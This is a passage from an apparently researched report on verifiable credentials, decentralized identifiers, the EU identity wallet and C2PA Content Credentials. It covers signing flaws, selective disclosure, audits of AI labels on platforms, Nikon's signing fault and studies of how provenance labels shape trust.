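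JOSE has the reverse problem, because the signature protects the address of the context but not the file at that address. If the file changes, a program that reads the credential as linked data can extract different statements from the same signed bytes. Dan Brickley, one of schema.org's developers, warned that such changes could "radically reshape" the statements and that people underestimated the risk (quoted on a W3C mailing list by Patel-Schneider, 2021). *Add context integrity approach for VC-JWTs* (mprorock, 2023) proposed that issuers include a hash of each context in credentials signed with JOSE.

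The fix is for software not to trust a context automatically. According to a directory of standards at Web of Trust, Data Integrity software must compare every context with known good values and support stored copies. A program can also rewrite an incoming document with its own copy of the context before acting on the document, so that each key has the meaning the program expects.

Developers knew about this danger for years and still made mistakes. Mastodon, a social network that runs on thousands of independent servers, uses an older kind of linked-data signature. In May 2026, CIRCL's *GHSA-9RFG-V8G9-9367* (2026) described a flaw in Fedify, a toolkit for building compatible servers. JSON-LD offers many ways to write the same graph, so an attacker could rearrange a signed message and change how servers interpreted it. A copy of the advisory at Corgea adds that Fedify did not seem to rewrite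 messages with its own context, a step Mastodon had added a few years earlier. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found a related flaw in Mastodon, and OSV's *CVE-2026-46349* (2026) lists the repaired versions. Mastodon had also made a simpler mistake. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-50128 Detail* (2026), it had defined one JSON-LD term wrongly, so messages with valid signatures did not protect a property meant to stop websites from falsely crediting people as authors.

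### Revealing one field

The wholesaler needs to know that Anna is allowed to buy refrigerant, but not her birth date or address. She can't delete those fields from her credential, because its signature would then fail verification. Selective disclosure lets her show some fields of a signed credential and hide the rest.

SD-JWT, which the internet standards body IETF published in 2025, does this with hashes. For each of the four fields about Anna, the regulator's software picks a random value, called a salt, and hashes the salt, the field's name and its content together. It signs a credential that contains only the four hashes, and gives Anna the salts and contents separately:

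```
signed:     { "issuer": "regulator", "hashes": ["1c9e...", "b07a...", "e2d4...", "5f31..."] }

disclosure: ["x8Qm...", "certifiedFor", "refrigerants"]
```

Anna's wallet sends the signed part and this one disclosure. The wholesaler's program hashes the disclosure, finds the result in the list and checks the regulator's signature. The salts keep the other fields secret. Without salts, the wholesaler could hash each of the roughly 36,500 birth dates in a century and see which one matched.

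However, Anna sends the same hashes and the same signature every time, so two wholesalers who compare records can tell they dealt with the same customer, even if neither learned her name. Issuers can reduce this problem by giving her a batch of single-use credentials with different salts.

BBS, a signature scheme named after the cryptographers Boneh, Boyen and Shacham, avoids the repetition. The issuer's software turns the fields into numbers m₁ to m₄ and combines them into one point on an elliptic curve. Leaving out some details,

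B = P + m₁H₁ + m₂H₂ + m₃H₃ + m₄H₄ and A = B / (x + e),

where P and the Hs are public points, x is the regulator's private key and e is a random number. The signature consists of A and e. Anna's wallet doesn't send them. It disguises the signature with fresh random numbers and produces a proof that it knows a valid signature on four fields, one of which is "refrigerants". The wholesaler checks this proof with the regulator's public key. The next wholesaler receives a proof with different numbers, so the two cannot link them unless Anna reveals something unique, such as her position in the status list.

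This protects Anna, but an investigator can't show from the proofs alone that the same person made two purchases. BBS is also less mature. Alkhraishi and colleagues report that W3C's version is technically complete but cannot become a standard until the IETF finishes the underlying scheme. BBS does not resist attacks by quantum computers, and the security chips in phones generally do not support it.

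Longley warns that graph-based methods may reveal something about the fields that the holder removed, because the blank-node labels and the order of the statements depend on the whole graph. Software for selective disclosure therefore relabels the blank nodes using a secret key.

### Decentralized identifiers

The issuer in Anna's credential is `did:web:regulator.example`. A DID has three parts: the letters `did`, the name of a method, and an identifier whose form depends on the method. A program that looks up a DID receives a DID document, which lists the controller's public keys and what each key is for:

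```
{ "id": "did:web:regulator.example",
  "verificationMethod": [{
    "id": "did:web:regulator.example#key-1",
    "type": "Multikey",
    "controller": "did:web:regulator.example",
    "publicKeyMultibase": "z6Mk..." }],
  "assertionMethod": ["did:web:regulator.example#key-1"] }
```

The method determines where the document comes from. With `did:web`, the program fetches it from the regulator's website, so the check relies on the domain name and the site's certificate. With `did:key`, the identifier is an encoded public key, so the program can build the document from it. Nobody has to run a server, but the owner can't replace a stolen key without changing the identifier. Other methods, such as `did:ethr`, record key changes on a blockchain, where no single company can alter them.

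Control of a DID proves control of a key but does not show who the controller is, and anyone can create thousands of `did:key` identifiers in a second. With `did:web`, a wholesaler at least learns which domain the issuer controls. An overseer would also want to know which keys the regulator used two years ago, but plain `did:web` provides only the current document. Credentials work without DIDs, since the data model also accepts ordinary web addresses as issuer names.

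### The formal objections of 2021

In 2021 W3C's working group proposed the core DID standard for final approval. Google, Apple and Mozilla filed formal objections, so W3C's Director, Tim Berners-Lee, had to rule on them. Their main complaint was that the standard defined no methods. A program can't look up a DID without software for its method, so two products could both follow the standard and still be unable to read each other's identifiers. W3C's list already contained more than 50 methods, and Mozilla argued that developers had more incentive to invent new ones than to make existing ones work together. Mozilla also objected to methods built on blockchains such as Bitcoin's, because of the electricity they consume.

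The standard's supporters replied that the group's charter had excluded methods from its work. They compared DIDs with web addresses, whose general syntax became a standard separately from schemes such as `http` and `mailto`. They argued that developers could now experiment with methods and that the best would win. They could also cite 46 implementations submitted to the group's test suite. However, those tests covered the syntax and the documents, and the objectors had not claimed that these were unworkable.

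On 30 June 2022 the Director overruled the objections, and W3C published the standard that July. The Director accepted that the common syntax was useful in itself, but conceded part of the objectors' case by calling on the group to propose standard methods next and demonstrate that they worked together.

Later events have mostly supported the objectors on interoperability. By the time of the decision there were 103 experimental methods, and a verifier that supports three or four of them can't read the rest. Developers have favoured a few simple ones. The examples from Alkhraishi and colleagues use `did:key` and `did:web`, neither of which needs a blockchain. The supporters were right that people would find uses for a common syntax, and developers have since proposed using it to identify AI agents.

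### The EU wallet and other adopters

The EU wallet is a phone app for proving identity and storing documents such as driving licences. The underlying regulation, dated 20 May 2024 in the European Commission's *New round of EU Digital Identity Wallet implementing regulations adopted*, requires every member state to offer at least one wallet. Citizens don't have to use it, according to *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)* from RIA, Estonia's information-system authority.

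The Commission's technical framework requires the core identity data in two formats, mdoc and SD-JWT VC. Mdoc is a binary format that the standards body ISO published in 2021 for driving licences on phones. SD-JWT VC adds a few fixed keys, such as the credential type, to SD-JWT. Both use salted hashes for selective disclosure. Neither needs RDF, JSON-LD or DIDs, and wallets recognise issuers through X.509 certificates and official trust lists. W3C's data model is optional, and only for some less strictly regulated documents.

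In 2024, a speaker at FOSDEM, an open-source conference, predicted that verifiable credentials would probably be the basis for EU identity cards. The first detailed EU rules, from late that year, named version 1.1 of W3C's model alongside the ISO format. Europe did adopt the pattern of issuer, holder and verifier, but in formats from other standards bodies, which was less than supporters of linked data had hoped for.

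The wallet is also late. Member states had until 24 December 2026 to provide one. Early that year the EU's cybersecurity agency reported that no wallet had been deployed or certified, according to Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets* (2026). According to *Status-Check* (2026) by Namirial, which sells wallet services, by spring the technical framework had reached version 2.8 and the Commission had published 31 implementing acts. In September, Liang's *Europe’s digital ID wallets move from pilots to public rollout* (2026) reported that Romania had since launched an app called ROWallet. But in Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026), published on 2 December, a Latvian official said that practically no country would meet the deadline. The Commission was still working on the certification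 requirements, so an app in public use was not necessarily a certified wallet.

Privacy is another open question. Digital rights groups told Euronews (*One wallet, 27 systems*, 2026) that the safeguards were not ready and that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track. Verifiers could, for example, track people by matching the hashes that repeat each time someone presents the same SD-JWT or mdoc credential, unless issuers supply single-use copies. In 2024 a group of cryptographers urged the Commission to use schemes like BBS instead.

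W3C's own format has spread in narrower fields. TruAge, an age check for American shops, contributed technology to version 2.0 of the format. More than 95,000 retailers are eligible to use TruAge, but that figure does not measure how many do. FOREU4ALL's *Verifiable Credentials (VC) Data Model* lists European university projects that work with the model, mainly for digital diplomas. A UN protocol for tracing goods, hosted by the UN's computing centre, UNICC, relies on credentials that link to one another. A product's credential may lead to a certificate for its factory and then to records of its materials. In 2026 the protocol's developers proposed that software should check each linked credential's signature and status before drawing conclusions from it.

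### Why simpler formats won in identity wallets

Simpler formats have displaced linked data in government identity wallets but not in supply chains or education, largely because verifiers in these areas have different needs. A shop that checks someone's age needs one field from one issuer, and two programs can agree on what "birthDate" means without a JSON-LD context or an RDF graph. Someone who traces a battery back to a mine has to combine statements from a dozen companies, a task RDF is designed for.

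Developers also had practical reasons to choose JOSE or mdoc over JSON-LD. JOSE libraries existed in every major programming language, and mdoc was already used for driving licences. Security was another reason. On a W3C mailing list, Poulsen (2020) quoted an earlier message whose author argued that plain JSON "does not have these issues" because it never needs to fetch a remote context. The flaws of 2026 support that argument, since they arose in software that verified one form of a message and acted on another.

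An AI overseer's needs are closer to those of the supply-chain investigator. To trace the chart in the heat-pump report, she has to join the heating company's log with the chart firm's. She can still use linked data for this without signing graphs. The chart firm writes its log in JSON-LD, signs the exact bytes with JOSE, and includes a hash of each context. Her software checks the signature before merging the statements. She then has to keep the original file, because the signature covers the whole log and cannot be used to verify a single statement copied out of it.

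## How Content Credentials were designed, 2019 to 2026

The chart in the market report is an image, and copying it doesn't copy the company's logs. Content Credentials store a signed history in the file. Their designers at C2PA chose to sign exact bytes instead of RDF graphs. Early versions still used verifiable credentials and schema.org terms, but C2PA removed both in 2024.

### Origins and versions

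The Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes provenance data for media, began in November 2019. Its founders were Adobe, Twitter and *The New York Times*, according to DCMI, the organisation behind Dublin Core. In February 2021 six companies and organisations set up C2PA to write a technical standard: Adobe, the BBC, Microsoft, the chip companies Arm and Intel, and the photo-verification software maker Truepic. C2PA published a draft that September and released version 1.0 in January 2022. In 2024 it sent version 2.1 to the standards body ISO for fast-track approval, according to slides by C2PA (2024).

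The version history in the specification, C2PA (2026), runs up to version 2.3. These are the main changes, with those of version 2.4 added:

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | January 2022 | First release |
| 1.4 | November 2023 | Support for Office documents and e-books |
| 2.0 | January 2024 | Signatures identify hardware and software, not people; C2PA introduces its own trust list |
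| 2.1 | September 2024 | A history must start with the file's creation or with the opening of an earlier file; fixes for publicly known security flaws |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | A standard way to look up lost manifests |
| 2.3 | December 2025 | Support for live video and plain text |
| 2.4 | 2026 | Details of the AI model; support for web pages and source code |

### What a manifest contains

A manifest is the signed data structure that holds one Content Credential. Suppose the chart agent uses a drawing program called ChartDraw, which contains an image model. In simplified form, the chart's first manifest might be:

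```
assertions
  actions        created 2026-03-02 10:15 by ChartDraw 3.5,
                 source type: trainedAlgorithmicMedia
  content hash   8e41...
  thumbnail      (a small copy of the chart)

claim
  generator      ChartDraw 3.5
  created        actions 5c0a..., content hash d713..., thumbnail 90be...

signature        b2f6...
  certificate    ChartDraw
  timestamp      2026-03-02 10:15
```

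Assertions are statements about the file. The claim lists the assertions with a hash of each one. ChartDraw signs only the claim, but the signature also protects the assertions because the claim contains their hashes. If someone changes the source type to `digitalCapture`, the term for a camera photo, the actions assertion no longer matches its hash in the claim, 5c0a. If they also update that hash, the signature no longer matches the claim.

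A claim can also have a second list, for "gathered" assertions, which come from elsewhere. C2PA attributes only the created assertions to the signer. A caption that a person typed would go in the gathered list. Carroll and colleagues had proposed a similar distinction for RDF in 2005, between asserting a graph and quoting it.

The manifest goes inside the image file, so the content hash has to cover a file that will contain the hash. ChartDraw solves this by leaving the manifest's bytes out of the calculation. In a JPEG file, the manifest also comes before the image data, so its length affects the position of everything after it. ChartDraw therefore embeds a blank manifest first, with about 25 kilobytes reserved for the signature, and then fills in the hashes and signature without changing the total length.

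Finally, ChartDraw sends a hash based on the signature to a timestamp service, so that the manifest can stay valid after the certificate expires.

### From generation to publication

A designer at the heating company opens the chart in an image editor and rewrites its title. The editor checks the first manifest, copies it into the new file and adds a second:

```
assertions
  ingredient     parent: the first manifest, hash 47aa...,
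                 result of check: passed
  actions        opened the ingredient
                 edited, source type: humanEdits
  content hash   03fd...
```

An ingredient is an existing file that someone used to make a new one. The hash 47aa ties the second manifest to the first, so nobody can later substitute a different history. The editor records the result of its check because nobody can repeat the whole check using the edited file alone. The original pixels are gone, so the first content hash no longer matches anything in the file. An overseer has to trust the editor's result unless the chart firm has kept the original.

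The company's publishing software then adds a third manifest, which contains the action `published`. This is an update manifest, a type used for changes that don't alter the content. It has no content hash of its own and permits only four kinds of action: publishing, opening, editing metadata and removing assertions. The overseer can see from it that the software published the chart, but not whether the user had authorised publication.

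She also wants to know where the plotted numbers came from. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026), a white paper based on version 2.4, shows how a program can list the inputs to a generated image, such as prompts, reference images and model settings, as ingredients. ChartDraw could list the prompt and the sales table this way, and the overseer could compare the table with the company's database.

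But if the prompt contained confidential sales figures, publishing the chart would reveal them too. A later program can therefore redact an assertion, which means removing it from an earlier manifest. The earlier signature remains valid because it covers only the claim, which still contains the assertion's hash. The program must record what type of assertion it removed, and it may never remove the actions or the content hash. Adding random bytes before hashing can keep outsiders from guessing the removed text from its hash, as salts do in SD-JWT.

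### What a validator checks

A validator is a program that checks manifests. Given the published chart, it does the following:

1. It finds the last manifest in the file, here the one from the publishing software.
2. It checks the signature, the timestamp, whether the authority has revoked the certificate, and whether the certificate leads to an authority on its trust list.
3. It hashes each assertion again and compares the results with the claim.
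4. It follows the ingredients back to the earlier manifests and checks those.
5. It hashes the image again and compares the result with the latest content hash, which is in the editor's manifest.

If someone makes one bar of the published chart taller, using a program that leaves the manifests in place, the first four checks pass and the fifth fails. If they then open the chart in software that supports Content Credentials and save it, the software writes a new manifest with a correct content hash, and all five checks can pass. The actions listed in the manifest do not include the change to the bar. C2PA explains in its guide for newcomers that whoever signs the new manifest implicitly vouches for such unrecorded changes. The overseer can still detect the problem, because the new manifest should record that the ingredient failed its check, but she would miss it if she looked only at the overall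 result.

### Hard and soft bindings

The content hash is a hard binding, which matches one exact file. Many websites resize images and delete their metadata on upload, which removes the manifest. A soft binding can help find the manifest again, using either an invisible watermark in the pixels or a fingerprint, which is a soft hash of the visible content.

The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Durable Content Credentials* describes how a watermark can be used to recover a missing manifest. When a program signs an image, it also hides an identifier in the pixels and stores a copy of the manifest online. Anyone who later finds the image without its manifest can decode the identifier and use it to look up the stored copy. With a fingerprint instead of a watermark, the checking program searches a database for similar images.

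The recovered manifest does not fully replace the lost one. Its content hash will not match the resized chart, and a watermark may survive an edit that makes one bar taller. The overseer learns which image the copy probably came from, but she must compare the two by eye to see whether they show the same figures. This is why the specification forbids using a soft binding in place of a hard one. Someone also has to keep the online store running for as long as people may need the records.

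### The trust list and the conformance programme

A signature from ChartDraw is of little use if ChartDraw lets its users sign false histories. C2PA therefore opened a conformance programme for products in June 2025, with separate public lists of products that create manifests, products that check them, and certificate authorities that issue signing certificates. ChartDraw's maker must have ChartDraw accepted as conforming before it can get a certificate that leads back to the trust list.

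In its first phase, the programme had little outside checking, and companies declared for themselves that they met the requirements. Audits would have been complex and C2PA wanted to launch quickly, according to *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), a talk summary from Trust Over IP, a group that works on digital trust.

Products also receive an assurance level based on how securely they are built. The programme started with two levels, and Google's Pixel 10 phone was the first device to reach the higher one, as Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* reported. November slides by LF Decentralized Trust (2025) mention four levels. Each signing certificate records the level, and Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* notes that a particular copy of a product may have a lower level than the product's maximum. An overseer who needs strong evidence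 should check the level in the certificate, because the signing key may have been easier to steal for one "trusted" manifest than for another.

Since version 2.2, the list has covered only certificates issued specifically for signing C2PA claims, so an ordinary document-signing certificate from a listed authority does not count. Entries can also have start and end dates, which a validator compares with the manifest's timestamp. If C2PA stops trusting an authority in 2027, a chart signed in 2026 can still pass validation.

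The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* describes a separate list for timestamp services. Validators may also accept other authorities, and users can add signers they know personally, as PGP users could.

### Why C2PA dropped W3C's formats

Version 1.0 allowed a manifest to name the people who had worked on a file and include their W3C verifiable credentials, which gave readers another reason to trust it. A manifest could also give details such as the author's name in an assertion based on schema.org's term `CreativeWork`. Version 2.0 removed both features, along with ways for others to endorse a file and for creators to state whether developers could train AI on it.

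| | C2PA since version 2.0 | W3C's credentials and linked data |
|---|---|---|
| Data format | CBOR, a compact binary relative of JSON | JSON-LD |
| The signature covers | The exact bytes of the claim, using COSE | The RDF graph or the exact bytes |
| The signer's identity | An X.509 certificate | Often a DID |
| Who the signer is | A program or device | Any issuer |

Only the assertion for photo metadata, such as the camera model and location, still uses JSON-LD, and it is limited to a fixed set of terms.

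C2PA has explained some of these choices. Its version history calls the change in 2.0 philosophical because manifests would no longer represent people and organisations as participants. C2PA's *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation* describes the new focus as "machine" identity, meaning the identity of the application, service or device that signs. Slides by Trust Over IP (2024) add that `CreativeWork` was dropped partly because it did not securely bind a person's identity to the content. The software's signature proved only that someone had entered a name, so a person could be named without having agreed to it.

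C2PA also cites privacy as a reason to leave people out of the standard, since photographers then don't have to identify themselves. The World Privacy Forum, a research group, warns that companies could still override C2PA's privacy guidance in their own products. It notes that C2PA's analysis of possible harms includes loss of control over personal information.

C2PA justifies its choice of X.509 certificates by their decades of use in secure web connections and signed PDFs. This fits one of its stated design goals, to invent as little technology as possible. C2PA stores manifests in JUMBF, a container format from the JPEG standards, because JUMBF can already hold several manifests, point to their parts and mix data types. Timing probably mattered too, because W3C did not finish its method for canonicalizing RDF graphs until 2024, more than two years after C2PA's first release.

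The choice has drawbacks for an overseer. She needs software to translate a manifest before she can pool its statements with those in a PROV log. A large quantum computer could also break every signature method in version 2.3, whereas W3C's list for credentials includes some that should resist one.

### The identity assertion

Since version 2.0, the signature on the edited chart identifies the image-editing software, not the heating company. A rival could use the same software to make a fake chart with the company's logo, and a validator would report the fake chart's manifest as trusted too.

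In 2024, a separate body, the Creator Assertions Working Group, filled this gap with an extension called *Identity Assertion*. It lets a person or organisation use their own key to sign a list of hashes of selected assertions. The heating company would include the content hash in its list, which ties its signature to this particular chart. The signed list goes into the manifest as another assertion, and the image editor then signs the claim as usual. The overseer gets two signatures, one from the program and one from the company. C2PA now recommends the extension to organisations that want to identify themselves.

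Organisations can sign with an X.509 certificate. Individuals can use an aggregator, a service that checks several pieces of evidence of who they are and vouches for their identity, as the Content Authenticity Initiative's *CAWG identity assertions* explains. Aggregators brought verifiable credentials and DIDs back to Content Credentials. The April 2024 draft of the Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* added W3C verifiable credentials, and aggregators identify themselves with DIDs.

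The weakness of DIDs also returned, because anyone can create a `did:jwk` as easily as a `did:key` and use it to sign a credential that names somebody else. The Initiative's software library therefore treats all aggregators as untrusted unless they are on an explicit list, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Using the CAWG identity assertion*. The working group has joined the Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF), an industry body, but DIF's *Progress Report from the Creator Assertions WG* describes a continuing debate about which DID methods to recommend or require. Google, Apple and Mozilla had complained in 2021 that the DID standard left this question open.

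### Marking content as AI-made

The terms for source types come from IPTC, the news industry's standards body. IPTC's *Digital Source Type* is a list of terms for how an image came about, each with its own web address. IPTC also publishes the list as RDF, so C2PA uses a linked-data vocabulary without using RDF itself. Four terms matter most for AI:

| Term | Meaning in a manifest |
|---|---|
| `trainedAlgorithmicMedia` | A model made it without existing media as main inputs |
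| `compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia` | A generative model added to, corrected or enhanced it |
| `compositeSynthetic` | It combines several elements, at least one of them from generative AI |
| `humanEdits` | A person made the changes |

IPTC added the second term for images in which a model fills in a missing part or extends the picture beyond its frame, as *New Digital Source Type term added to support inpainting* explains. IPTC recommends that image generators write the first term into a file's ordinary metadata or into a C2PA manifest. Anyone can change ordinary metadata without being detected unless a manifest's content hash covers it.

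In a manifest, the term usually describes one action, not the whole file. In the white paper's example, a program opens an existing picture and a model enhances it. The example marks the enhancement `trainedAlgorithmicMedia`, although the white paper's table suggests the composite term for an enhanced file. Software that searches manifests for `trainedAlgorithmicMedia` and ignores the action it describes would wrongly label the whole picture as AI-made.

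The heat-pump chart is also hard to label. If the chart agent wrote a short script and an ordinary plotting program drew the bars, no model produced the pixels. IPTC has a term for pictures of data, `dataDrivenMedia`, but defines it in terms of human programming or creativity, and no person wrote this script. The software maker has to choose a term, and two makers could reasonably choose different ones.

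A source type does not identify the model, but version 2.4 added an AI disclosure assertion that can include the model's name, an identifier and the degree of human oversight. An overseer could use this to find out which model drew the chart. However, the assertion is optional, and the only field Google's code requires in it is the type of model, such as "diffusion". The levels of oversight are "fully autonomous", "prompt guided" and "human validated". "Human validated" is the signer's statement that a person checked the result, which an overseer would still have to confirm.

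Programs can also mark which part of a file a model changed. C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026) lists the parts that can be marked as areas of an image, paragraphs of a document, and segments of audio or video. If a model had rewritten only the second paragraph of the market report, a PDF of the report could record that.

### Plain text

An image file has room for a manifest, but a plain text file contains only characters. Version 2.3 introduced a way to write the manifest in invisible characters. Unicode, the standard for text characters, includes 256 invisible characters called variation selectors, which normally adjust the look of the character before them. A byte also has 256 possible values, so a program can turn each byte of a manifest into one variation selector and add them all to the end of the text.

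The company Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* states that these characters survive copying and pasting. Encypher wrote C2PA's text specification and sells related services. Even if the characters do survive, the manifest is lost unless someone copies the text to its very end. Correcting one comma breaks the content hash. The characters are easy to delete, and Encypher's own software returns the text without them when it extracts a manifest. Most of them take four bytes each in the usual encoding, so a 10-kilobyte manifest adds almost 40 kilobytes, which may be more than the text itself.

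Version 2.4 added two more methods. A program can put the manifest, or a link to it, in a comment in source code and similar files, or in a web page's header, which readers don't see. The heating company could use the header for its online report and list the trade association's page as an input, but that would not show whether the page supports the 12%.

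## Content Credentials in use: audits, attacks and laws, 2023 to 2026

A reader who sees the heat-pump chart on LinkedIn will probably never open its manifest, so she will probably learn that AI made the chart only if LinkedIn finds the mark in the file, interprets it and displays a label. Cameras and image generators with Content Credentials began to reach the market in 2023. By 2025 outsiders had begun to measure how often all these steps worked, and they found low success rates. Researchers also found ways to get genuine signatures on misleading images. Several governments have since made marks on AI output compulsory.

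### Labels on social media

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, ran its first audit of AI labels in October 2025. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, all of which had promised to label such content. The platforms labelled 169 of the posts, about a third. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own AI tool, and Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings.

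In March 2026 Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. IPTC (2026) then worked out which marks the platforms had recognised:

| Platform | Share labelled | Marks recognised and missed |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Recognised OpenAI's and Google's, missed Meta's |
| Pinterest | 67% | Recognised OpenAI's and Meta's, missed Google's |
| YouTube | About 50% | Recognised OpenAI's, missed Meta's |
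| TikTok | About a third | Missed Meta's |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images | Recognised some of Meta's |

OpenAI and Google put IPTC's term for AI-made media in a C2PA manifest. Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee but puts the same term in ordinary, unsigned photo metadata. LinkedIn seems to read manifests but not photo metadata, and Instagram seems to do the reverse. Pinterest reads both, but its software can't interpret Google's manifests, which have a more complex structure than OpenAI's and follow a different version of the specification. LinkedIn and Pinterest each missed one of the three companies, which would explain why both scored 67%.

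IPTC recommends that generators write both the signed and unsigned marks. This would lead to more labels, but a platform that accepts the unsigned mark will also accept a forged one. Google Search is stricter. According to Search Engine Roundtable, it shows a manifest's details only if the signing software uses version 2.1 or later and the certificate comes from an authority on C2PA's trust list. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator in 2025 that platforms sometimes use manifest data only internally, without showing it to users.

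Every platform except Instagram improved between the two audits. But both audits tested an easy case, because the content came from large companies' tools. Someone who wants to deceive can choose a generator that adds no mark. A missing label therefore doesn't show that a person made an image, and an overseer should ask for the original file.

### Signed images on news sites

News publishers have more reason than social networks to show where their pictures come from. IPTC uses a crawler named Metawatch to measure how many do. Each month it visits several hundred news sites and downloads the main image from up to 20 recent articles on each.

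In July 2026, IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) reported manifests in 15 of 6,845 images, or 0.22%. Four of the 15 were on IPTC's own website. OpenAI had signed six, Adobe three and the design company Canva two. None carried a camera maker's signature. Thirteen passed validation. One failed because its bytes had changed after signing, and the other because its certificate had expired.

By 1 November the share had risen to 0.54% of 7,350 images, or about 40, according to IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026). In the same run, all four signed images on IPTC's own site failed validation, so even an organisation that promotes Content Credentials can have trouble publishing them intact.

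Other metadata is also uncommon. IPTC's *About Metawatch* (2026) compares its results with a 2018 study in which 80% of news images had no embedded metadata. In September 2026, 89.3% had none, though the two studies chose images differently. Some publishers remove metadata themselves. Others use delivery networks, which store copies of a site's files close to its readers and may strip metadata when they resize images. Metawatch checks only the final image, so its results usually don't show whether someone removed a manifest or never added one. Publishers can fix the problem. None of *USA Today*'s images carried a credit in 2019, but 95% did in 2026. Over four monthly Metawatch runs, however, twice as many publishers lost all their metadata as began to include some.

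PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* reported in 2025 that camera makers and publishers were each waiting for the other to adopt the system. Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones signed only pictures with AI edits, so an untouched photograph had no credential to prove it was real.

Television has more steps to update, and a single step without support for the signatures is enough to lose the provenance record. The Japanese journalist 小寺 (2026), in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報*, notes that Sony has sold a video-signing camcorder since 2025 and that Adobe's Premiere editing program supports the signatures. But specialised news-editing programs do not, and broadcasters would also need new archive software, video servers and encoders.

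### Nikon's revoked certificates

On 27 August 2025 Nikon released software that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs. Eight days later Nikon confirmed a fault found by Adam Horshack, a photographer who studies its cameras. The Z6 III's multiple exposure mode, which merges several pictures into one, accepted images the camera had not taken, and the camera then signed the result as its own.

PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how Horshack used the fault to get a signature on an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. The file passed validation because its signature came from a genuine Nikon key and nobody had changed the picture after signing, but the signature falsely implied that the camera had photographed a real scene.

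Nikon suspended the service, which stopped other owners from getting certificates, but cameras that already had one could go on signing. Nikon then told customers it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates* (2025). The revocation also affected photographers who had used the feature honestly.

heise online's *Photo news* reported that other validation sites still accepted the false images. An overseer who relies on an old photograph therefore needs to find out which device signed it and whether the maker has since reported a fault, as well as whether a validation site accepts it.

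### Reversal attacks and linked watermarks

An attacker can also make a real image look synthetic. Young and colleagues use the term "reversal" for attacks in either direction. For example, someone who wants to discredit a genuine photograph of a flooded factory could open it in an AI editor and remove a speck of dirt. The editor records that AI changed part of the image and signs the manifest. If a platform then labels the image only as "AI-generated", it will lead viewers to dismiss the flood as fake, even though the manifest contains no false statement.

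The study proposes showing people where the edit is, beside a small copy of the original, so they can see that AI changed a speck and not the water. This requires generators to record the area they edited and platforms to keep that detail. Platforms that use a one-word label discard it.

To pass off an AI image as a photograph, an attacker needs a trusted signer's signature, which could be made with a key stolen from a poorly protected device. To counter a stolen key, C2PA has to learn of the theft and update its trust list, and validators have to use the new list, since a better display does not help in this case.

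Young and colleagues also examined what a validator can safely conclude when part of the evidence is missing. They assumed that a generator adds a manifest and an invisible watermark, stores a copy of the manifest online and records a fingerprint of the image. They found 60 combinations of results that a validator might get. Only 20 justified high confidence, and all of these came down to two situations:

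- The file still has its manifest, the signature is valid and from a trusted signer, and the content hash matches.
- The manifest is missing, but the watermark leads to the stored copy, and the content hash in that copy matches the file.

The study recommends that public tools show only these two types of result and leave weaker clues, such as a fingerprint match on its own, to investigators.

A watermark linked to a manifest can restore a fully checkable record only if the platform removed the metadata without changing the picture. Many platforms also resize or recompress pictures, so the content hash no longer matches and the result falls short of high confidence.

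The study cites research in which attackers removed watermarks almost completely with little damage to the image, and it predicts that advanced attackers, such as states, will defeat manifests, watermarks and fingerprints. A public watermark detector helps attackers, who can keep altering an image until the detector no longer finds the watermark. Images with only black and white pixels are hard to watermark.

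Where the signing takes place matters as much as the method. The owner of a personal computer can alter almost any program on it, including the one that writes manifests. Software is harder to alter on phones, and harder still in data centres, so the study concludes that media generated and signed by a cloud service deserve the most confidence. This conclusion suits Microsoft, which sells cloud services and helped to found C2PA, but the technical reasoning does not depend on that. The study acknowledges that cloud signing is of little use to someone who films an attack without internet access.

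When no marks survive, investigators can turn to AI detectors, programs that look for traces of generation in the image itself. Microsoft's researchers estimate that their detectors are right about 95% of the time for known generators, provided nobody has tried to fool them. Off-the-shelf detectors do much worse. The researchers warn that a better detector can cause more harm when it fails, because people will have learned to trust it.

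### How labels change what people believe

A correct provenance label can still mislead people. In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023) showed social media posts to 595 people in the US and UK. Provenance details often made participants doubt deceptive images, especially when the details showed that an image combined several pictures. But when the record was incomplete or failed validation, some participants also doubted honest images, because they confused the reliability of the record with that of the picture. Records do fail in normal use, as the broken manifests on IPTC's own site show.

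Labels on text have a similar drawback. In *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated, Even if True or Human-Made*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested them in two experiments with 4,976 people in the US and UK. Labeling a headline as AI-generated lowered belief in it, whether it was true or false and whether a person or an AI had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of labeling the headline false. Participants tended to assume that AI had written the entire article without supervision.

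In *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images* (2025), Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people in the US and EU to judge claims that came with AI-generated or human-made images. Labels on AI images made people less likely to believe false claims, as intended, but also less likely to believe true ones. When some images had labels, people found false claims more credible if they came with an unlabelled, human-made image, apparently because they took the missing label as a sign of truth.

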